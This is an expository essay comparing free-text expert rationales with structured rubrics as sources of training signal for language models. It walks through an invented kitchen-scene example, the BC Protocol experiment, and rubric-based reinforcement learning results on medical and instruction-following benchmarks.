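# Free-text rationales and structured rubrics as ways of turning expert judgment into training data

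## How expert judgment becomes training data

Free-text rationales and structured rubrics are two ways to turn an expert's judgment of a piece of work into training data for a language model. A rationale is the expert's written or spoken explanation of a verdict. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring the work. Developers use these methods, or simpler ones such as a choice between two drafts, because much of what people ask language models to write has no answer key.

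Training can proceed without an expert when an answer key exists. A program runs the model's code against test cases, or compares its final number with the known solution, and the result serves as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues note in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works well in mathematics and programming. However, there is little a program can check this way in an open-ended medical answer.

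Court verdicts are an unreliable check on the quality of legal writing. In *JudgmentBench*, a set of 30 legal tasks with judgments from practising attorneys, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a strong brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours the client. A measure based on verdicts might therefore reflect the cases rather than the writing. Fiction has no equivalent of a verdict, and Zou and Xu (2026) start *BC Protocol* from the premise that creative judgment has no single correct answer.

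The line between checkable and uncheckable work is blurry. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict real human choices across 42 tasks, such as which papers win prizes and which code changes a project accepts. They compared models that used only executable checks, models that added written criteria, and models trained directly on the texts. They estimated that checks and criteria together captured at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Even in mathematics, checks don't fully determine preference, since a proof checker can pass two proofs of the same theorem without settling which one mathematicians will admire. Language models proposed the written criteria, so the figures reflect what can be put into words, which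 may be more than an expert would think to say.

Who judges also matters. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared expert and lay readers choosing between human and AI passages. When the AI text came from a prompted model, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for lay readers. Lay readers tended to reward a passage that "flows well" or was easy to follow. Experts pointed to particular images and to over-explanation, and their reasoning was often similar.

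In machine learning, "supervision" is the information that steers training, such as a correct answer, a score, a choice or an example to imitate. An expert's judgment becomes supervision only once the expert records it in some form. The training procedure has to infer anything missing from that record or work without it.

### One judgment, four records

In an invented example, a novelist has two drafts of a scene in which a twelve-year-old girl, the narrator, watches her uncle beat her father in the kitchen. Earlier chapters have shown her looking away from whatever frightens her. In Scene A, the beating takes one short sentence. Then the kettle boils, and the girl gets up to turn it off and counts the spoons in the drawer. Scene B describes each blow and the blood on the tiles, and the girl says she was terrified. An editor who reads both would print Scene A.

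Suppose the editor's form has preset dimensions, a fixed set of qualities that every scene receives a score on, here from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4 | 5 |
| Vividness | 2 | 5 |
| Character | 5 | 3 |
| Pacing | 4 | 3 |

Forms like this are in use. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one for short stories, with a five-point scale for complexity that runs from "very simple with no elaborate elements" to highly complex and elaborate throughout. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) prompts a language model to act as a fiction editor and score one craft metric at a time from 1 to 10, ignoring the others and citing evidence from the story.

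The editor's form shows where each scene is strong and lets a reader compare both with hundreds of others scored the same way. But the totals don't reflect the editor's preference for A, which scores 15 to B's 16. Giving character more weight would put A ahead again, but it wouldn't explain why A's 2 for vividness isn't a fault. The editor thinks the scene works because it holds back, and that holding back works because of who is telling the story. With another narrator the 2 might be a failing, and no single set of weights on separate scores can express that dependence.

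A prompt-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one particular task must contain. For this scene the editor might write:

- Essential: the reader can tell who attacked whom, and that the father is badly hurt.
- Essential: the narration keeps to what this girl would notice and say.
- Important: a physical detail carries the fear she does not name.
- Optional: something familiar from earlier chapters reappears in the kitchen.
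- Pitfall: the scene avoids announcing what the reader should feel.

The four labels come from Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics have 7 to 20 items. Scene A does well on this list and Scene B fails the second, third and fifth items, so the rubric ranks the two scenes correctly and also shows the novelist what to fix. It can do both because the editor had already worked out what the scene needed and had written the link between narrator and narration into a criterion. But a reader can't recover from the rubric why the criteria matter, or anything the editor didn't think to list. A third draft could satisfy every item and still be lifeless.

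In practice, rubrics often mix items specific to one prompt with preset dimensions that would suit almost any prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training on general text, gives an example for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts. Five of the rubric's ten items are specific to the request, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five cover general qualities such as clarity, engaging language and consistent style.

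A pairwise comparison leaves the shortest record, "A is better." That verdict reflects everything the editor responded to, including things the editor could not have named. Yang and colleagues see this as the attraction of the format, but they note that the result is hard to break down into reusable criteria or audit later. The record doesn't show whether A is good or only less bad than B, or whether the editor liked its restraint, a particular detail or its shorter length. The last possibility is a practical worry because Gunjal and colleagues report that models trained on preferences tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting.

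With a free-text rationale the editor writes a note:

> I prefer A. She has looked away from everything that scares her since chapter one, so when she gets up for the kettle I know how frightened she is. B tells me she's terrified, so I stop working it out. I did wonder if A was too cold. It would be if the narrator were a neighbour watching through the window, and then I'd want more of the violence. I would cut the spoons, though, because the kettle is enough.

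In a note from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), one expert reader prefers an excerpt because its "sparse, telling details" let readers draw their own conclusions, while the narrator of the other excerpt states them. In *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), Zou and Xu describe the typical shape of such reasoning as a verdict with its reason, then a competing consideration, then a choice that takes both into account.

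The note about the kitchen scene records the condition under which the restraint works, a case in which the verdict would flip, and a fault in the winning draft. It contains no number and no indication of how much each reason weighed. The expert reader just mentioned ends by observing that the preferred excerpt has more swearing, and nobody could tell from the note whether that mattered a lot or not at all. A more serious doubt is that the editor may have liked A at once and composed the explanation afterwards, which would make the note a post-hoc rationalization rather than a report of what produced the verdict.

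### From record to model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from general text trains further to reproduce example texts. Each update makes the next token of the example (a word or a piece of one) a little more probable. The example can be the editor's note, with the two scenes as the prompt, so that the model learns to write similar notes, or it can be Scene A, so that the model learns to write similar scenes. Zou and Xu used the first approach, training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 expert explanations.

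A reward model is a model trained to score outputs. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by taking the language model itself and training it further on pairs in which people have marked the better text. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives to the two scenes. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, which reflects the fact that the bare comparison didn't record how good either scene was.

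A language-model judge can work without new training. A developer puts the rubric or the 1-to-5 scale into a prompt, adds the scene, and asks an existing model for a score. Developers can also train a judge, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tune theirs to write a line of reasoning and then the rating.

Reinforcement learning can use either kind of scorer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the better-rated ones more likely. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model, again Qwen2.5-7B, wrote sixteen answers per prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them against the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to about 1,000 examples with expert-written rubrics. According to Lambert, fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, while reinforcement learning from human feedback shows it what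 a better response looks like and which ones to avoid. The editor takes no part in the loop, so if the record omitted something, the scorer has to fill the gap from its prior training, and the model is then trained repeatedly on the resulting scores.

### Asking, combining and training

Anyone who turns expert judgment into training data has to choose what to ask the expert, how to combine the answers, and how to train on the result. Yang and colleagues name these three choices in passing when they ask how expert judgment should be "elicited, aggregated, and used as supervision". People who argue about rubrics often fail to separate them, partly because "rubric" can mean the questionnaire the expert fills in, the sum of the answers, or the reward used in training.

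An objection to weighted sums is not necessarily an objection to rubrics, because a rubric can be scored without one. Gunjal and colleagues tested the same kind of rubric both ways. In one version, a judge model checked each criterion separately and a weighted sum produced the reward. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, and this version had the strongest results overall. Zou and Xu object to both the sum and the rubric. They say that the sum leaves out interactions between qualities, and that making an expert report dimension by dimension damages the judgment before any scores are added. A single overall rating partly addresses the first objection but not the second.

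Developers combine judgments across people as well as across criteria. If three editors split two to one over a scene, a majority vote discards the dissenter's judgment, even though the dissenter may have had the best reason. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Calibrated Surprise* that pooled votes pull the training target towards average taste and so work against exceptional writing. This is a fair concern about crowds, but it applies much less to comparisons made by one good editor.

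The format that people fill in also doesn't have to be the format that trains the model. Lambert describes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which people write general principles, a language model uses them to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices become the training data. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) works in the opposite direction, drawing new criteria from comparisons during training. Language models wrote the main rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* from reference answers, so the expert's contribution is indirect. Spoken explanations change on the way too. In Zou and Xu's procedure, a second person questions the expert aloud, and the recording is transcribed, cut and formatted before a model sees it. When an experiment finds that one format beats another, any of the three choices could be responsible.

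Some researchers want experts to explain their judgments, some want them to write or approve rubrics, and others want to collect only verdicts and have a model supply the reasons. They disagree on four questions. The first is whether scoring qualities separately loses the links between them, as the editor's form lost the link between vividness and narrator, and whether a better criterion or another way of combining scores can restore those links. The second is whether experts can say how they judge. If the editor's note is an explanation constructed after the decision, a model trained on it learns that explanation instead of how the editor judged. The third is what training on written reasons achieves, since even with an accurate note, a model might learn to sound like the editor without coming to prefer Scene A. The fourth is how much work each method takes. Zhang and colleagues point out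 that recording one's reasoning takes far longer than giving a label. A rubric also takes a lot of work to write, but a machine can then apply it to every later draft.

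## The case for asking experts to explain themselves

Zou and Xu, who work on fiction, make the fullest case for rationales. They think an editor who rejects a scene has already weighed three things together: what the author is trying to do, what a reader expects at that point, and how people would really behave in that situation. By the time the editor can say "this doesn't work", the three have merged into one judgment, so they think reporting it dimension by dimension damages it.

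In an example Zou and Xu take from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective called Ed insults a film star in a bar because he takes her for a call girl who had surgery to look like the star. His partner Jack recognises her but doesn't stop him. Ed's mistake is believable because he comes from a police family, thinks only about his cases and career, and knows nothing about Hollywood. The audience makes the same mistake because earlier scenes have introduced a prostitution ring that offers call girls who look like celebrities. Jack's silence is also believable, since he likes to create small dramas. This explanation doesn't fit well into a form with separate boxes for character, plot and surprise, because Ed's ignorance is part of his character but matters because of what the plot has set up, and the surprise depends on both.

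Zou and Xu object to fixing a list of qualities, such as character and plot, beforehand and filling it in for every work. They don't deny that these qualities are real, and they are happy to use the same words as labels once the judgment is made.

Zou and Xu want reasoning that moves from a verdict through a competing consideration to a choice, like the editor's worry that Scene A might be too cold. They call this decision-turn reasoning and believe that models learn more efficiently from it than from plain description, because its wording shows how one quality depends on another. They observed this in practice and report no measurement of it.

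They also accept that a written explanation leaves things out, and they deliberately exclude personal taste (such as disliking second-person narration), working habits (such as writing the ending first), and bare intuitions (such as "this sentence doesn't read right"). Excluding these intuitions may discard much of an editor's skill with prose.

### The tree that failed

Zou and Xu began with their own rubric, which had six top-level dimensions. Each had two or three sub-dimensions, and some of those split into two or three more. Annotators had to work down this tree to score every creative decision in a story.

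Zou and Xu report that the scheme failed in practice. Annotators would conclude that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but find no branch of the tree that matched the problem. The workflow still required a score, so they would assign the fault to some branch, and the record misrepresented their judgment.

Zou and Xu say the damage came from combining a preset list with a rule that every sample must cover the whole list, rather than from the size of the tree. They say that a list of five dimensions, or even of only their three favourites (intent, audience and reality), would have the same flaw, but it would be harder to notice.

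This is a clear hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. Zou and Xu don't report how many annotators they used or how far the annotators disagreed, and they give no examples of the distorted scores. Either fatigue or badly chosen sub-dimensions would explain much of what they describe. They didn't try a short form, or a long one with optional boxes, and either would have helped show whether the problem was the number of dimensions or the requirement to cover them all. A box marked "fails as a whole" might also have preserved some of the annotators' judgments.

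They compare their change of method to the history of speech recognition, where Frederick Jelinek's team at IBM gave up hand-written linguistic rules in the 1970s and 1980s and let statistical models learn from data. The comparison does count against designing an elaborate tree in advance. But Jelinek's models didn't learn from linguists' explanations either, so someone could use the same comparison at least as well to argue for collecting only verdicts.

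### Older ways of drawing out reasons

Researchers were trying to get experts to explain how they make decisions long before language models existed. In the 1980s, builders of expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written if-then rules) employed knowledge engineers to interview specialists and turn their answers into rules.

In the think-aloud protocol, a person talks continuously while doing a task. Ericsson and Simon (1980) theorized in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. In the critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues published in 1989, an interviewer asks an expert to go back over a past decision, typically one made under pressure, and together they reconstruct the reasoning.

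*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared reports that people gave during a decision with reports they gave afterwards. The reports given during the decision contained more separate pieces of reasoning and gave more insight into the intermediate steps. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, also distinguished thinking aloud from describing or explaining one's thinking. An editor who justifies a verdict to a colleague is explaining. Most of the rationales now proposed as training data are also explanations, which the older researchers treated with more caution than thinking aloud.

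Researchers in language processing took up rationales for a different reason, to give a classifier extra information. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One of the three highlighted the phrases that supported the correct label in 1,800 reviews, about eight or nine phrases in each. For every highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a separate timing study, highlighting roughly doubled annotation time for three of four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the fourth.

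A highlight records much less than a written reason, and one of their side findings shows why. Two annotators sometimes marked overlapping text as evidence for opposite verdicts. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The verdict depends on how the flaws relate to the whole film, and a highlight can't record that relation. This is a small, early example of what Zou and Xu want written reasoning to preserve.

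A follow-up, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010), found that highlights produced by a program helped the classifier as much as human ones. The gain in that task seems to have come from highlighting the right words, whether a person or a program did it.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced free-text explanations on a large scale. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, a sentence saying that an adult "holds a stick" contradicts one saying that the adult is walking away empty-handed, and the annotator writes down why. The researchers chose ordinary language over a formal notation because readers can understand it and people find it easiest to produce. More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote the explanations.

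To control quality, the researchers required workers to highlight the important words first and then use at least half of them in the explanation. Still, 11% of the explanations followed an empty template ("just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other), and the researchers had them rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, they still found an error rate of 9.62%, and nearly 20% for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. The workers were paid strangers explaining simple inferences about everyday scenes, so we can't infer from these figures what a specialist would write.

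The best argument for rationales in this work is that explanations are much harder than labels to get right by using shortcuts. Models can often guess the label from the second sentence alone, because words like "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions. A network that saw only that sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. However, adding explanations to the training did not improve label accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. These were small networks that predate current language models.

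### The BC Protocol

Knowledge engineers interviewed experts and had to turn what they heard into if-then rules, but much of it didn't fit. A language model can train on the expert's sentences unchanged, so Zou and Xu think the engineers' interviewing methods are worth reviving.

Zou and Xu argue that experts skip steps when they explain their judgments. An experienced editor sees at once that a scene fails, but when asked to write down why, gives a polished conclusion and leaves out whatever seemed too obvious to mention. Zou and Xu therefore add a second person to question the expert. In their procedure, the BC Protocol, which is named after the two of them, Bo Zou (B) asks the questions and Chao Xu (C) is the expert in fiction.

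Zou and Xu put the most weight on the first step, choosing the expert and the questioner. The expert brings long experience. The questioner should be quick at abstract reasoning and at spotting gaps in an argument, and should know enough to follow the expert without sharing the expert's assumptions. A complete outsider who asks a novelist why a passage is good gets a beginner's lecture, while a fellow novelist doesn't ask about the missing steps because they seem obvious to both. How much the questioner needs to know depends on the field. Someone with general scientific training can notice a broken inference in physics, but a questioner who hasn't read widely won't notice when an expert in fiction skips a step.

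Zou and Xu have two absolute requirements. Both people must care more about getting the reasoning right than about looking clever, and the questioner must be hard to satisfy. They have no test for either trait, or for the four less strict ones on their list, so for now only people who have used the method can pick a good pair.

The expert and the questioner then talk as equals about one creative decision at a time, because an expert who feels like an authority, or like a witness being questioned, starts to perform and gives finished conclusions. They talk instead of writing because experienced writers delete their false starts by habit. Hesitation in the expert's voice also shows the questioner where to ask more.

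The questioner has no script, but keeps intent, audience and reality in mind and asks about whichever one the expert has passed over. This is how Zou and Xu keep their three constraints after ruling out a form that lists them. The difference from a form is small, since an expert who keeps getting questions about the audience is in effect reporting on it. But the questioner asks only where there seems to be a gap, and only about the case in hand. Nobody discards a sample for covering only one of the three constraints.

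Zou and Xu's strongest tool is the counterfactual question. The questioner finds something the expert has assumed without saying so, changes it, and asks what would follow. Suppose the editor of the kitchen scene has explained that the kettle works because the girl always looks away from what frightens her. The questioner could ask what would happen if she were telling the story at forty. The editor had assumed that a child was speaking, and now has to work out whether a grown woman's silence about the beating would read as fear or as evasion. Asking whether the kettle would fail if the girl didn't look away would only repeat the editor's point. The questioner can also offer a deliberately wrong inference ("so the less violence on the page, the better?") for the expert to correct. Zou and Xu advise at most one such question for each stretch of reasoning, and only at a natural pause.

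The questioner also decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the matter felt obvious, and the unspoken steps probably lie beyond that point. The questioner stops when no doubts remain and further questions would only make the expert invent reasons. Judging when to stop may be the weakest part of the method, and Zou and Xu are frank about it. Stopping too early leaves a step hidden, while going on too long fills the transcript with rationalizations that a later reader may be unable to tell apart from the expert's actual reasons.

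Last, an editor transcribes the recording with its hesitations and slips, splits it into single judgments, removes small talk, minor questions and fragments whose reasoning has gaps, and writes the rest up as paragraphs. The editor should keep the expert's doubts and self-corrections. Zou and Xu estimate that an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 usable samples, though in their own experiment about three hours yielded 20.

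### What the experiment measured

Zou and Xu tested the protocol on themselves. They took 20 explanations from their conversations about mystery and detective fiction, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics, without using the conversations. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored all 40 from 1 to 5 on five qualities, one quality at a time, for a total of 600 ratings. The models were not told which method had produced each text.

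In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the method made no difference. Agreement among the three judges is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone | p | Judges' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.256 | −0.01 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.859 | 0.38 |
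| Naturalness of reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | below 0.001 | −0.06 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | below 0.001 | −0.14 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.101 | −0.03 |

The lowest-scoring dialogue sample beat the highest-scoring solo one on naturalness by a wide margin. But the judges' instructions defined naturalness as visible trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. People do these things whenever they talk, on any subject, and the editing rule was to keep them in, so a rambling conversation with no useful content might score well too. Zou and Xu expect that an expert talking alone into a recorder would preserve more false starts than an expert writing. They didn't include that condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to having a questioner and how much to speaking instead of writing.

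The two methods tied on unstated premises, which is more worrying for the protocol because the questioner is there to bring those premises out. The judges also agreed most on this quality. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have credited technical terms that only point to a premise, or that Xu is unusually explicit even when writing alone. Both are possible, and the second would be a reason to repeat the experiment with other experts. Counterfactual reasoning, which their best questions should produce, scored close to the bottom of the scale in both groups.

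Zou and Xu also describe themselves as an untrained pair and predict that a questioner trained in these techniques would do better on completeness, premises and counterfactuals. The prediction is reasonable and testable, but it fits poorly with the rest of their method. They argue at length that choosing the right people matters more than teaching them a procedure, and it is hard to think of a pair better suited to the BC Protocol than B and C.

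Solo writing scored clearly higher on information density, meaning how much independent reasoning a text holds for its length. Zou and Xu had predicted this. They interpreted it as a sign that an expert writing alone compresses finished conclusions into jargon, and they consider the looser spoken version better material for teaching a model to think like an expert. The scores don't show this, though it may be right. Taken at face value, they indicate that Xu's written explanations contained more reasoning per sentence than the spoken ones and left about as many premises unstated.

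The agreement figures raise a further problem. Zou and Xu attribute the negative value for naturalness to the difficulty of measuring agreement when nearly all the scores within a group are the same. This explanation holds only if they calculated agreement inside each group. Across all 40 samples, three judges who gave one group almost all fives and the other almost all ones would agree almost perfectly. The averages still leave little doubt that the judges saw the same large difference in naturalness. They offer no such reassurance for completeness and counterfactuals, and Zou and Xu concede that agreement fell short of their hopes. The small advantages for dialogue on those two qualities could easily be noise.

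*QUIET* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill in blanks in mainly Chinese stories, gives reason to be careful with panels like this. It also used three model judges, and their scores for a single requirement differed nearly as much as scores for unrelated requirements would be expected to, which suggests that the judges had no common standard. Zou and Xu chose models over people because scoring 40 texts on five qualities is tiring for people and because others can rerun a prompt, and no human reader compared the two sets.

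Zou and Xu argue that scoring preset dimensions one at a time destroys a judgment, but they evaluated their own data by having models score five preset dimensions one at a time. When they interpret the results, they insist that naturalness and density make sense only when read together, which is their own objection to rubrics. This weakens the possible defense that a transcript's qualities are easier to separate than a novel's. A simpler test would have been to show experienced editors both explanations of the same decision and ask which one they would rather learn from.

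Using the same expert for both sets rules out the possibility that one set came from a better judge of fiction. But it also meant that Xu wrote the control samples knowing what the experiment was meant to show. The experiment also covered only one pair of people and one genre, a limit that Zou and Xu acknowledge. They later fine-tuned a model on dialogue explanations but didn't train another on solo ones for comparison, so the extra value of the conversation remains a conjecture.

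Other researchers doubt that experts should do the explaining at all. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how mathematics tutors reply to the mistakes of children in the first five school grades. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o real exchanges with expert and novice replies, and had it infer a second guide to how the experts decide. They then had a model and people with no experience of tutoring mathematics write replies using one guide or the other, with roughly 90 people in each group. For both the model and the people, the guide inferred from experts' behaviour led to better replies than the guide based on interviews.

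This result is a serious concern for anyone planning to interview experts, but it doesn't quite apply to Zou and Xu's argument. A three-step guide is a general policy, and the BC Protocol is meant to move experts from general policies to the details of one decision. Cho and colleagues also give some support to the complaint about preset forms. They list a flexible output structure among the conditions for success, and in one version they had required the model to produce exactly three steps. A closer test, which their study didn't include, would compare the model's inferences with transcripts of experts answering hard questions about the same children.

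## The case for rubrics

The editor's note on the kitchen scene explains one choice between two drafts. If a model writes ten thousand more drafts, someone has to work out what the note implies for each one. A rubric removes most of that work, because the editor has already turned the judgment into questions that another person or a model can answer about any draft.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, calculate that an ordinary reinforcement learning run on 12,519 medical prompts takes about a million gradings, because the model writes sixteen answers to each prompt and goes through the prompts five times. Doctors couldn't read a million answers, but a model can grade them all against criteria that doctors wrote once. Rubrics can also be reused in testing. Licensed clinicians wrote the rubrics for DistressBench, which Scale Labs released in October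 2026 to measure how chatbots respond to users in distress. Developers can grade later chatbots by the same standard without consulting the clinicians again.

### A score with its reasons attached

In one published example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The rubric has seven items. The two essential items are using the right formula and recommending about 150. The three important items are explaining why the patient should get only part of the full amount at first, showing the calculation, and using the patient's figures correctly. An optional item covers judging the severity of the illness from the figures, and a pitfall item covers the risks of overcorrection.

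A judge model gives each item 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is the verdict on an item and w is its weight. The division makes rewards comparable across long and short rubrics. If the only item is "the answer matches the known solution", the formula gives the ordinary verifiable reward that developers use in mathematics.

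Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so the weights in this example add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every item except that it recommends 400 milliequivalents scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. A developer can see from the seven verdicts that the dose is wrong, which a bare rating of 8 out of 10 would not show.

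The example also shows a weakness of the sum. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, yet an answer with more than double the recommended dose earns 81% of the reward. Capping the score whenever an essential item fails would prevent this.

Separate verdicts also make it possible to repair the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes how experts at Surge AI test each criterion before anyone trains on it. The expert who wrote the criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge model agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words,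 and the judge then gave the right verdict in both directions. A misunderstanding like this would be much harder to find and fix if the judge gave only a single overall score.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge give a single overall rating. With this method, nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can in principle notice that a wrong dose ruins an otherwise good answer. However, they prompt the judge to return only the rating, so a developer can't see which item lowered it. This loses some of the transparency that is a main reason for writing a rubric. Asking the judge for both the verdict on each item and an overall rating might recover it, but they don't report trying this.

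Rubrics also help weaker models apply a standard. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with each of four judges, once using rubrics and once using simple ratings. The trained models scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% without. Rubrics raised the score most with the smallest judge, from 22.0% to 26.7%, but by only 0.1 points with one of the larger judges.

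In a separate test, judges had to distinguish about 3,000 clinician-approved answers from versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size did better with a rubric. The approved answers had probably served as references for the rubrics, which would make those answers easier to recognise. But rubrics written without a reference answer also beat simple rating, so this can't be the whole explanation.

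### Preset lists and rubrics for one prompt

Zou and Xu's complaint about preset lists mostly doesn't apply to a prompt-specific rubric, since an expert who has read the task can leave out pacing if it doesn't matter there. The expert can also write down that one quality depends on another, as the editor did for the girl's narration. The rubric can still omit a merit nobody foresaw, because the expert usually writes it before seeing most of the drafts it will be used to grade.

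Gunjal and colleagues compared preset rubrics with prompt-specific ones. The preset rubric applied the same four criteria to every prompt: the answer is correct, complete, concise and practically useful. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing requirements and common mistakes.

This is plausible, but the prompt-specific rubrics also had the advantage that a model had written them from reference answers. The item "recommends about 150" gives the judge the right dose, while "contains correct information" leaves the judge to work it out. Part of the benefit may come from having an answer key. This is a good reason to prefer specific rubrics for factual work, and the Surge AI team advises rubric writers to put answers into the criteria for this purpose. It helps less with the kitchen scene,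 which has no comparable fact to put in a rubric.

Writing a specific rubric well depends on understanding the request. In an example from the Surge AI team, a user who fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal words would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and training on it would teach the model to ignore context. Surge AI's rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing criteria.

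### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method improved on simple rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Because GPQA-Diamond isn't graded with a rubric, the gain there suggests that the models learned something beyond how to satisfy checklists.

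A further experiment separates the possible sources of the gain. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Simple rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
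| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat simple rating by 12.0 points, but showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points without any rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but it led by only 0.3 points. This still supports rubrics, because the model that wrote that variant's criteria had no reference answer to work from, and the criteria were about as useful as the answer itself.

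The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though physicians also wrote the criteria for the test. The 1.1-point gap may not be meaningful, since a full rubric scored 37.2% in another experiment with a similar set-up. These figures support using rubrics more than they support paying experts to write them, because in this experiment a reference answer was enough for a model to produce a rubric that worked as well.

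Details that look important in a rubric also made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall items left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall items didn't help because a model struggles to predict which mistakes will be common. The wording of these items may also be a problem. The pitfall in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", and a judge could easily give an answer credit for leaving the risks out.

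Several of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the results. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a supplier of training data. In October 2025 Scale AI promoted their method to business customers as a way to lower costs, increase transparency and tighten control. Surge AI, which produced ComplexConstraints, also sells data from expert annotators. The finding that physicians' rubrics gave no advantage is more credible because it comes from a company that sells expert work.

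ComplexConstraints is the most direct test of rubrics that experts wrote from scratch. Each prompt combines many requirements in one request, such as a schedule with conflicting demands, and its rubric has 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The Surge AI team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of the 1,000 examples, with a reward equal to the share of criteria each answer satisfied.

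On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the score of an untrained model about sixty times larger. The model also improved on two benchmarks from other teams. On Meta's AdvancedIF, the share of tasks it passed rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, its score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, although all the training prompts were single requests.

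The team compares the AdvancedIF gain with the 6.7 points that Meta's researchers gained on the same benchmark using model-written rubrics. It calls this comparison "suggestive rather than controlled", because the two projects used different starting models and training methods. All the ComplexConstraints results also come from a single training run. The team didn't train the same model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, which it would have needed to do to find out whether the experts mattered.

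*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* also cites a benchmark on which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. This seems to conflict with the physicians' result from Gunjal and colleagues. The results probably differ because their model could consult a reference answer, so its rubrics already contained an expert's knowledge.

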